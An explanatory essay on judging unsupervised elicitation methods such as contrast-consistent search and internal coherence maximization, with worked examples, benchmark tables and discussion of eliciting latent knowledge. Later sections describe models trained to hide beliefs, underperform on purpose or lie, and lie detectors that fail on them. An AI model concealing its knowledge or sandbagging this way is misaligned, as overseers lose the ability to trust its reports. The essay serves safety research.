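# How to tell whether unsupervised elicitation of a model's knowledge works

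## Unsupervised elicitation and the methods being judged

Unsupervised elicitation is a family of techniques for getting accurate answers from a language model without labels that mark which answers are correct. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training it absorbs a great deal of information, and researchers use the term latent knowledge for the part that its answers do not show. Some techniques try to reach this knowledge by changing how the model answers, and others by reading an answer from the numbers inside the network. The techniques are meant for questions that people cannot check, so it is hard to tell whether they have worked.

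### The trouble with human labels

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. They train a network on a very large body of text, which gives a pretrained (or base) model, and then adjust it with human-written examples or human ratings. Both stages can pass on people's mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model that imitates human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and that a model that learns from ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. They attribute these errors to the training objective rather than the model's ability, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix the problem.

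Experts make such mistakes too. Many physicists had expected that a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, would not occur. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the interaction can occur under specific conditions, and GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for it that another OpenAI model later proved. If those physicists had been labeling statements for a training set a year earlier, some would probably have marked the statement that it can occur as false, and training would have pushed the model toward their answer.

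Unsupervised elicitation only makes sense if the model already has the knowledge that labels would provide. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, think pretrained models represent concepts such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness richly enough that later training need only elicit them. For methods that read a model's internals, Burns and colleagues say the model must be able to judge whether a statement is true and must actually do so while processing the text. They add that it is unclear when these conditions hold.

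Unsupervised elicitation still requires some human input. People choose the questions and write the prompt, and for some methods they also state which answers contradict one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, that their algorithm still needs human input such as a task description. Easy-to-hard generalization, a related approach, does use labels, but only on easier questions where people can supply good ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study the two approaches side by side in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

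### Prompts, probes and scores

The simplest way to get a judgment from a model is to ask for one. A model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. An evaluator can ask "Is 22+59=237?", look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and subtract the logarithm of the second from that of the first. The result is a truth score, which is positive if "Yes" is more probable. Asking the question alone is called zero-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the evaluator first lists a few other questions with their answers, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

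Zero-shot scores are often skewed because a model may favor one answer word whatever the question. Burns and colleagues correct for this by setting the cut-off so that half of the predictions fall on each side. This needs no labels, but it assumes that about half of the right answers are "Yes".

Two measures are common in this field. Accuracy is the share of items on which the method agrees with the golden labels, the reference answers of a benchmark. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 3.0 and 1.2, and two false ones score 2.0 and 0.5. A rule that accepts every positive score calls all four true, so its accuracy is 50%. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on how the items are ranked, so a badly placed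 cut-off doesn't lower it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

Other methods look past the output. As a network processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These are the activations. Researchers usually take them at the last token, when the network has the whole text behind it. A probe turns such a list φ into a probability that the text is true:

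p = σ(θ·φ + b)

Here θ holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie. Finding θ by logistic regression is routine when labels are available, but the methods below have to find it without labels.

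### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, relies on the fact that a clear-cut question cannot have both "Yes" and "No" as its correct answer. It writes each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Such a contrast pair contains one true text and one false text, and nobody has to label which is which. CCS then runs the language model on both texts and records the activations for each.

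The two halves of a pair differ in both truth and last word, and the difference in last word is much easier to find. CCS therefore subtracts the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts with their own mean. Suppose that along some direction the word "Yes" contributes 10 and "No" contributes 0, while a true text gains 1 and a false text loses 1. The cat question, whose answer is yes, gives 11 for its "Yes" half and −1 for its "No" half. The question about 22+59, whose answer is no, gives 9 and 1. The group means are 10 and 0. Subtracting them leaves +1 and −1 for the cat question and −1 and +1 for the arithmetic question, so the remaining values depend only on truth. (If every question in the set had the answer "Yes", the means would be 11 and −1, and the subtraction would remove the difference due to truth as well.) Burns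 and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they regard as less essential.

Next comes the probe. CCS adjusts θ and b to make two quantities small. Write p(yes) for the probe's probability that the "Yes" half is true, and p(no) for its probability that the "No" half is true. Then for each question

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The consistency loss is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to 0. With p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. CCS averages this total over all the questions.

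| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show why CCS needs both terms. With only the consistency term, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything, and with only the confidence term, it could do so by calling every text false. The fourth row shows why CCS subtracts the mean. Without this step, a probe that only detected the final word would output 1 and 0 for every question and have zero loss.

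Burns and colleagues run the optimization ten times from random starting directions and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that again needs no labels. The language model's own weights do not change. To answer a question, CCS averages the two available estimates that the answer is "Yes":

½[p(yes) + (1 − p(no))] = ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85

This is above 0.5, so the question would go on the "Yes" side if the probe's sign were known. The loss doesn't determine the sign, because it is zero both for a probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one and for a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues sketch a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side where the probe puts this compound statement is the false side. In their experiments,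 they instead scored both possible signs against the reference answers and kept the better one.

The losses use only one property of truth, which is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Critics of CCS later proved that any other property that flips between the two halves of a pair can satisfy the losses equally well.

### The top principal component

Burns and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, related to CCS, that does not use the losses. For each pair, it subtracts the centered activations of the "No" half from those of the "Yes" half. The two texts are nearly identical except that one is true, so the difference should mostly reflect truth, pointing one way when the answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no. In the toy case above, the differences are +2 for the cat question and −2 for the sum.

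Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the method uses only the top principal component, the direction along which the differences spread out the most. It splits the questions by whether they fall on the positive or negative side of that direction. Again, this doesn't determine which side means "Yes".

This assumes that truth causes more variation among the differences than anything else does. Burns and colleagues argue that a large spread need not mean much, because a network can stretch a direction in one layer and shrink it again in the next without behaving any differently. They also tried a version that looks for two tight clusters instead. It minimizes the variance within the clusters as a share of the total variance, a ratio that stays the same when a direction is stretched.

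### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, uses the model's predictions rather than its activations. It searches for a set of labels for a whole dataset such that the model can easily predict each label from the others. The labels then serve as examples in a few-shot prompt or as data for further training of the model (fine-tuning).

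The main ingredient is mutual predictability. Take a dataset D in which every item xᵢ has a provisional label yᵢ. Hide one label, put all the other labeled items in the prompt, and read off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Do this for each label in turn and add up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled items)

The highest possible value is 0, which would mean that the model is certain of each label given the rest. Wen and colleagues reason that P(D) will be high when all the labels follow a single concept that the model can apply throughout.

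There is a cheap way to get a high value, which is to label everything "True". A model whose prompt contains nothing but "True" will confidently predict another. ICM therefore subtracts I(D), a count of contradictions under a simple rule that the researchers supply. For math problems, two different answers to the same problem cannot both be correct. For comparisons, A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

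U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against contradiction, and starts at 50. (Wen and colleagues describe the function inside I(D) as a check that two labels are consistent, but the score only makes sense if it equals 1 for a pair that is not.)

They illustrate the score with four statements. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that hacking unit tests (getting a program past its automatic checks without making it work) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. Logic requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four possible labelings. A model with an ordinary grasp of harmlessness can predict the label of the second statement from that of the fourth, and vice versa, and will assign a higher probability to both being true than to both being false. So the labeling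 False, True, False, True should score well. The table gives numbers for this, using illustrative probabilities, α = 50 and natural logarithms.

| Labels of the four statements | Probability of each label given the other three | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
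| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The intended labeling scores much higher than the other two consistent ones. With these numbers, however, it scores lower than labeling every claim "True". I(D) counts each pair in both orders, so a contradiction subtracts 2 points, and with α at 50 a tiny gain in predictability is enough to offset that. Wen and colleagues likewise report that maximizing U(D) alone still leaves many contradictions, so their search removes them in a separate step.

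A search is necessary because the number of possible labelings doubles with every item, so a dataset of a thousand items has too many to try them all.

1. Pick a few items, typically eight, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw an item, which may or may not have a label already, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the current set. Unlabeled items with a logical tie to labeled ones have a much higher chance of coming up.
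3. If the new label contradicts an old one, go through the consistent ways of labeling the two items and keep the one with the highest U. The old label may be the one that changes.
4. Compare U before and after. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise undo it. Return to step 2.

The number T is a temperature, a term from simulated annealing, the optimization technique that inspired the search. It starts at 10 and falls to 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n, with a floor of 0.01. The search accepts a loss of 5 points with a probability of about 61% at the first step and about 2% by the thousandth. Accepting losses early lets the search get out of a poor arrangement before it settles.

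Each newly labeled item adds its own log-probability to the sum, and that can never be positive. Adding an item therefore raises U only if it makes the existing labels easier to predict or resolves a contradiction. A large α magnifies the negative term, and Wen and colleagues find that it can make the search reject new labels too often. They sometimes lower α to 20 or 30, based on the speed of the search rather than on validation data. The search starts with eight random labels because starting with none leaves the model without enough context to understand the task, and starting with a random label on every item tends to get the search stuck.

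The procedure's total computation grows with the square of the dataset's size because each evaluation of P(D) requires one run of the model for every labeled item, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. For large datasets with long texts, Wen and colleagues use a variant that splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all parts but one, and relabels the part left out. Within each group of logically connected items, they then use the model's most confident prediction to set the labels of the other items.

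U(D) contains no term for truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses the same score to infer how people of a given country or political affiliation would answer survey questions, repeating the search from several random starts and keeping the labeling that scores highest. ICM's labels depend on the prompt and on which concepts already stand out in the model's predictions. Wen and colleagues give the example of a person's private preference for poems about the sun, which ICM could not be expected to discover.

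### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

Bootstrapping uses the model's own predictions as the examples in its next prompt, without a score or a search. In the version of Shrivastava and colleagues, the model first labels a random batch of questions zero-shot. Eight of those predictions, half of them "True" and half "False", go into a prompt that the model uses to label a new batch. Predictions from that batch go into a longer prompt, with 128 examples, which the model uses to answer the test questions. The hope is that better examples produce better predictions, which then serve as better examples. But a systematic error in the first round could also carry over into later rounds.

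Shrivastava and colleagues also describe two refinements. One passes on only the 64 most confident predictions of each label from a batch of 512. The other repairs contradictions between rounds. If a math problem has several candidate solutions, the method labels the one with the highest truth score "True", provided that its score is positive, along with any others that reach the same answer. It labels the rest "False". The computation grows only in proportion to the number of questions. Although bootstrapping never computes mutual predictability, it may well increase it, since the model chooses each new label based on labels already in the prompt.

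Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, make this kinship precise. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In their example, 30% of diners have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never have mayonnaise; they divide evenly between mustard and something else on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and something else on fries. Mayonnaise is the least likely answer to each question separately, at 30% against 35% for either alternative, but mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair of answers, at 30% against 17.5% for any other pair. A model that labels questions together can therefore choose different answers than it would if it labeled each one separately.

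ICM's objective differs from coherence only in that it conditions each label on all the others, instead of just those before it. Suppose one diner in a hundred has pesto on both dishes and nobody combines pesto with anything else. Each pesto answer then predicts the other perfectly, so the pesto pair gets the top mutual predictability score of 0, the same as mayonnaise, even though the pair's joint probability is only 1%. In a simple bootstrap, each answer is added to the prompt for the next. With an idealized learner, this method samples sets of answers in proportion to their joint probability, so pesto would come up about once in a hundred runs and mayonnaise about thirty times. The procedure of Shrivastava and colleagues works in batches and takes the more likely label each time, so the result of Qiu and colleagues applies to it only loosely.

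## Stating the claim a result must support

Researchers usually judge CCS, ICM and bootstrapping by comparing the labels these methods produce with a benchmark's golden labels. A high score is evidence that the method labels that benchmark accurately. The people who develop these methods also want them to give answers that reflect the model's knowledge even where people are mistaken, to answer questions that nobody can check, and eventually to work on a model that hides what it knows. Including benchmark accuracy, that makes four claims, each harder to establish than the one before, and a result can be strong evidence for the first but almost no evidence for the others.

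| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The method labels a given benchmark accurately | Agreement with golden labels, compared with baselines and ceilings |
| Knowledge | The method reports what the model knows and not what people believe | Answers to questions on which the model and people differ |
| Reach | The method works where nobody can check | Tests that reproduce the difficulties of such questions, and an argument that the result carries over |
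| Concealment | The method works on a model that hides what it knows | Tests on models that demonstrably know one thing and say another |

Some uses need only the accuracy claim. If a company wants a model to sort customer reviews, its staff can check a few hundred labels by hand, and it hardly matters whether the labels reflect what the model knows or what it thinks people believe. Canavan and colleagues want to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could check those labels, so an inadequate method might appear to work until it failed catastrophically. This use needs the reach claim, and also the concealment claim if the systems hide what they do.

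A paper's wording can shift from one claim to another. Burns and colleagues define their task as answering each question correctly, which is a claim about accuracy, but describe their results as a step toward discovering "what language models know, distinct from what they say". Showing that a probe's answers are distinct from what the model says is still weaker than showing what the model knows. If a misleading prompt made a model give wrong answers, a probe that picked up common human opinion would get many of those questions right. Its answers would differ from the model's without revealing anything that people don't already believe.

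### What counts as knowing

A model can be wrong, so a method that faithfully reports the model's knowledge will reproduce its mistakes. To test the knowledge claim, an evaluator needs evidence, independent of the method, of what the model knows.

The easiest place to look for a model's knowledge is its ordinary answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the position that its usual assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The test samples five answers to each question and drops questions where the assistant disagrees with the established facts. The model then plays a character who holds the opposite view, and the researchers check whether a probe still recovers the default belief. This definition is clear and usable, but it covers only knowledge that the assistant readily states and that people can confirm, and latent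 knowledge may meet neither condition.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use looser criteria that cover more cases. They count an answer as a failure of elicitation if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. They think the best sign of such knowledge is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. They don't define knowledge formally. They bet that clear cases are enough for now, because every approach they have considered fails on one.

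### Translating the model or simulating a person

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Suppose the proposed actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The predicted footage shows a diamond, but the predictor could only get the footage right by taking the swap into account.

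The reporter can answer in two ways. A direct translator finds the part of the computation that represents where the diamond is and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position, maps it to a category such as "in the thief's bag", and answers no. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and answers yes.

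Training on human labels does not favor the translator over the simulator. Where people judge the scene correctly, both give the same answers and have the same training loss. Where people make a mistake, the simulator copies it and fits the labels better. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity to favor the translator, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and it could become more complex than the model of human reasoning if the predictor is large enough.

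Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels, so human labeling mistakes no longer favor the simulator, but the method can still find it. Representing what people would say helps a network predict human text. People who think a statement is true also generally think its negation is false, so a feature that tracks human belief can satisfy the CCS losses, just as a truth feature can. Christiano and colleagues had already described this weakness of consistency checks in general, noting that a bad reporter can learn to appear consistent. They left open the possibility that some check would make faking consistency require more computation than honest translation.

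Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and human belief separately. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly perpendicular to a truth probe. This is encouraging, but perpendicular probes can still give much the same answers. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reports more than 20 mutually perpendicular probes with similar accuracy on most datasets. *When Role-playing* also warns that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

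*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a case where what a model believes may differ from what is true. Researchers implanted false facts in a model, by prompting it or by training it on synthetic documents, and standard truth probes gave similar results for the implanted facts and genuine knowledge. The model may have come to believe the false facts, in which case the probes correctly detected its beliefs. Or the probes may respond to something else that implanted and true statements share, such as plausibility. In both cases, the probes would be marked wrong if they were scored on accuracy.

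### What CCS did and did not show

Burns (2022), in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, writes that the paper does not show that CCS can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, recover superhuman knowledge, or detect lies by an actively deceptive model. Burns also does not claim that two underlying assumptions hold: that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, and that future models will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer. Nor does Burns regard CCS as a finished tool, since it sometimes does no better than chance.

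According to Burns, the paper shows that CCS can sort question-and-answer texts into true and false with surprisingly high accuracy, using only the model's activations and no human supervision. It also shows that CCS can work when the model's outputs are unreliable, which suggests that the method does more than recover what the model says.

Burns nevertheless argues that these results could support the reach claim, because the main difference between current models and much stronger ones is that people can supervise only the current ones. A method that learns from human labels has to generalize from questions people can answer to questions they can't. A method without labels never depended on people's ability to judge the answers, so for that method the two sets of questions need not differ in kind. Success on human-level questions may then be meaningful evidence about superhuman ones.

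The argument removes one reason to expect failure, but Burns names others. A strong model might not evaluate whether the sentences it reads are true, much as MuZero, a game-playing system, has superhuman concepts that have no connection to language. The model might also represent both its own belief and what a human would say, and CCS might find the wrong one. Burns hopes to deal with this by listing all the model's truth-like features and using further unsupervised tests to pick out the right one.

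The possibility of finding the wrong feature weakens the argument more than Burns allows. Burns guesses that current models may have only one truth-like feature, which roughly corresponds to what a human would say is true. If so, CCS has succeeded so far by finding human belief. Its success would be some evidence that unsupervised search can find a truth-like feature, but very little evidence about which one it would find in a model with two.

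### The worst-case standard and the doubts at Google DeepMind

Christiano and colleagues hold methods to a much stricter standard. In their procedure, a "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a "breaker" looks for any possible case, however unlikely, in which it would produce a dishonest one. If the breaker can describe a coherent way for the predictor to work and a bad reporter that the training might select, the proposal fails, however well it does in experiments. They are this strict because a method that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and not enough time to develop another.

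Burns and colleagues treat the same problem as an empirical one on which researchers can make some progress with current models. The two approaches set different standards of proof, so a result can meet one without meeting the other. CCS's benchmark scores provide no support under the worst-case standard, because a human simulator could have produced them. They provide some support under Burns's standard, but how much depends on how likely the same scores would be if CCS had found human belief.

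Researchers at Google DeepMind were initially enthusiastic about CCS but became skeptical, even by the empirical standard. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS losses do not single out knowledge and reports experiments in which CCS finds other prominent features. Five of the six researchers reported being more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same is true of the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

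Their reasoning bears on Burns's argument. If the losses don't favor knowledge, any success must come from an implicit bias in the combination of loss, probe, optimizer and prompt. Nothing guarantees that this bias will be the same in a stronger model. They also expect a very capable model to represent the knowledge of many other agents, perhaps including one that is almost identical to the model but wrong about the point in question. A method could recover that agent's view and appear to work in nearly every case.

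That last worry is still mostly conceptual. The DeepMind researchers looked for cases where CCS clearly recovered another entity's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance, but mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still remained confident in the hypothesis, most of them at 90–95%. Their credences are about usefulness for alignment, so good benchmark scores wouldn't contradict them, and the 70% figure predates ICM. They said one thing that would change their minds is an objective way to tell whether the features a method recovers include the model's own knowledge.

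### Models that hide what they know

The concealment claim has the least evidence. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie because they knew of no suitable setup. Burns also explicitly assumes that the model doesn't try to obscure its internal representations. Canavan and colleagues likewise leave aside AI systems that might deliberately interfere with elicitation.

A direct test needs a model that is known to be hiding something, and it is hard to be sure that a model is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model may simply be carrying out a learned response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A model that plays a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt meant to induce lying may even change what the model believes, in which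 case its false answer is honest. The evaluator has to know which of these is happening to label the example correctly.

One solution is to build a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a particular flaw. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets out requirements for models that underperform on purpose. Such a model should underperform only where its overseer would also fail, as a model trying to avoid detection would. There should also be evidence that it still has the knowledge it withholds. Otherwise it may have lost that knowledge, leaving nothing for an elicitation method to find. If the knowledge is trivial to elicit, the model is an easy test, and success is only weak evidence that the method is strong.

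Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained 13 model organisms whose hidden beliefs appear in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. One reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers tested three detectors based on activations or output probabilities, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. The median was 0.81–0.85 when a prompt told the underlying models to lie, but 0.50–0.65 on the trained model organisms, where 0.50 is guessing. A fourth detector, which read the chain of thought, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there. Although these are lie detectors rather than unsupervised elicitation methods, the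 drop in the first three detectors' accuracy shows that a test with prompted lies can establish little about trained concealment.

Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Even with good model organisms, researchers can therefore only test detectors on models whose lies are already detectable in at least some setting, which excludes any model that hides its knowledge everywhere. For this reason, they distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among many in an audit, from a strong hope, that detectors will support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well beyond current methods.

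### Choosing questions on which the explanations disagree

Overall accuracy is poor evidence for the knowledge claim. Suppose people answer 930 of 1,000 yes-no questions correctly, and the model answers 950 correctly, including 50 of the 70 that people get wrong. A probe that perfectly reports human belief would then score 93%, and one that perfectly reports the model's knowledge would score 95%.

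| Questions | Number | Human-belief probe correct | Model-knowledge probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and model both right | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| People right, model wrong | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| People wrong, model right | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| People and model both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 930 (93%) | 950 (95%) |

The human-belief probe scores 93% overall and the knowledge probe 95%, but a little noise is enough to reverse their order. If the knowledge probe gave the wrong reading on a random 3% of questions, its expected score would fall to 92.3%. The gap is much larger on the 70 questions that people get wrong, where the human-belief probe scores 0% and the knowledge probe 71%, or 70% with the noise. On the 30 questions that only the model gets wrong, a probe that repeats the model's mistakes loses accuracy, but those mistakes are evidence that it is reading the model's knowledge.

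Benchmark choices that seem sensible can hide the difference or even reverse it, leading the evaluator to prefer the wrong probe. If the evaluator drops the 70 questions because people's answers to them are unreliable, the human-belief probe scores 100% and the knowledge probe 97%. If the evaluator instead uses people's answers as the golden labels, the scores are 100% and 92%.

A test is informative when the rival explanations predict different results. For example, on one task in Wen and colleagues' paper, human labels were 60% accurate and ICM reached 80%. However their errors overlapped, ICM must have been right on at least half of the items that people got wrong, so it can't simply have reproduced those people's judgments.

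A method that does not reproduce an ordinary viewer's answers could still reproduce those of a more thorough viewer. Christiano and colleagues consider getting correct labels for scenes that would fool a viewer by having a person operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then report what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would fail on these scenes, but one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of would pass. Exposing that reporter takes a trick that no person would understand, so nobody could supply the correct label.

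## Comparing accuracy with cheap methods and with supervised training

Accuracy is the easiest of the four claims to test because a benchmark comes with golden labels, but a score is hard to interpret alone. An accuracy of 77% would be impressive if simply asking the model gave 50%, but not if a prompt full of random labels gave 76%. The evaluator needs simple methods as baselines for the new method to beat, and supervised training as a ceiling to show how much room there was for improvement. Canavan and colleagues compare prompting methods and probes separately, with baselines and a ceiling for each group.

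| Comparison | What it involves | What beating or matching it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Asking the model directly | The method improves on the model's plain answers |
| Calibrated zero-shot | Asking, then moving the cut-off so that half of the answers fall on each side | It does more than correct a preference for one answer word |
| Random-label few-shot | A prompt with examples whose labels come from a coin flip | It does more than show the model the topic and format of the task |
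| Random probe | A direction drawn at random, with no training | Its training found a better direction than luck would |
| Top principal component | The direction along which the contrast-pair differences vary most | Its own objective adds something to the contrast pairs |
| Human labels | Training on the judgments of ordinary annotators | It is the better choice where only such labels exist |
| Golden labels | Training on the reference answers | A match means that the method made up for the lack of that many correct labels |

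Beating each baseline rules out one explanation for a good score. For example, a method may beat zero-shot prompting only because it shows the model what kind of question to expect, which examples with random labels would also do.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across benchmarks, because the baseline and the ceiling both vary. The gap recovered adjusts for this:

gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

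The share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that a method closes is 0% if the method only matches the baseline, 100% if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the baseline. The share is undefined when the baseline and ceiling are equal.

### How much CCS added

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, sorting news by topic and choosing the more likely ending of a story. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the labels, trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the rest. They used a logistic regression probe trained on the correct labels as an upper bound.

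| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | Top principal component | CCS | Supervised probe | Gap recovered by CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −14% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 22% |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 26% |
| T5 | 58.8 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 18% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 24% |
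| T0 | 90.5 | 65.3 | 77.6 | 90.5 | none to recover |

All six models date from 2022 or earlier, so the accuracies are out of date, but the same calculation applies to newer methods. On average, CCS was 4.0 points more accurate than asking the model directly, and the supervised probe was 16.5 points more accurate, so CCS closed 24% of the gap. The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test items. Asking T0 directly was already as accurate as the supervised probe.

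The 24% depends heavily on the baseline. CCS recovers 40% of the gap when measured from uncalibrated zero-shot accuracy, which averages 62.8%, and 63% when measured from 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Calibrated zero-shot is the fairest of these baselines, because calibration only moves a cut-off, which needs no labels and almost no computation. Calibration raised average accuracy by 4.4 points here, slightly more than CCS then added. It had the advantage of balanced data, since it assumes that the answers are evenly split. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that CCS had the same advantage.

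The gain also varies a lot between models, and T5 alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. Over the other four models, CCS averages 71.1% against 69.3% for calibrated zero-shot, and recovers only 13% of the gap. On RoBERTa it does worse than the baseline. The RoBERTa and DeBERTa results also involved some supervision, because Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on a labeled dataset about whether one sentence implies another. They did this because neither model can easily answer prompts otherwise.

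### The contrast pairs and the losses

CCS and the top principal component start from the same contrast pairs and center them the same way, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the CCS losses. The principal component averages 70.1% accuracy and closes 18% of the gap, compared with 24% for CCS. The version that looks for two tight clusters averages 70.2% and also closes 18%.

Gains over calibrated zero-shot give a better comparison of the two methods than the ratio of their raw accuracies. The gains are 2.9 points for the principal component and 4.0 for CCS, so the contrast pairs and the centering account for almost three-quarters of the improvement, and the losses add about a quarter. The ratio makes the losses look less useful, because the principal component reaches 98% of CCS's accuracy. But such a ratio is high for almost any two methods on yes-no questions. Calibrated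 zero-shot reaches 94% of CCS's accuracy, and a coin flip reaches 70%.

Even that quarter may come from CCS's adjustable cut-off. CCS learns the constant b, which shifts its cut-off, while the principal component method fixes the cut-off at zero. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so comparing the methods by AUROC would show whether CCS finds a better direction.

The two methods get similar results partly because their objectives are similar. Take a direction θ, and let u and v be the positions along it of the centered activations for the "Yes" and "No" halves of a pair. Both have a mean of zero, so the variance of their difference is

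Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv]

where E stands for the average over all the pairs. The first two terms are large when the positions lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when u and v have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A search for the direction of greatest variance therefore rewards much the same things as the CCS losses.

Later work supports the same conclusion. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra problem that a computer can solve directly, without the repeated random starts CCS needs. Finding a principal component is also an eigenproblem. The rewritten version of CCS performed about as well as the original across a range of datasets.

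### Probes with no training

Roger tested an even simpler baseline in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. CCS starts its optimization from a random direction, and Roger used such directions as probes without training them. They averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

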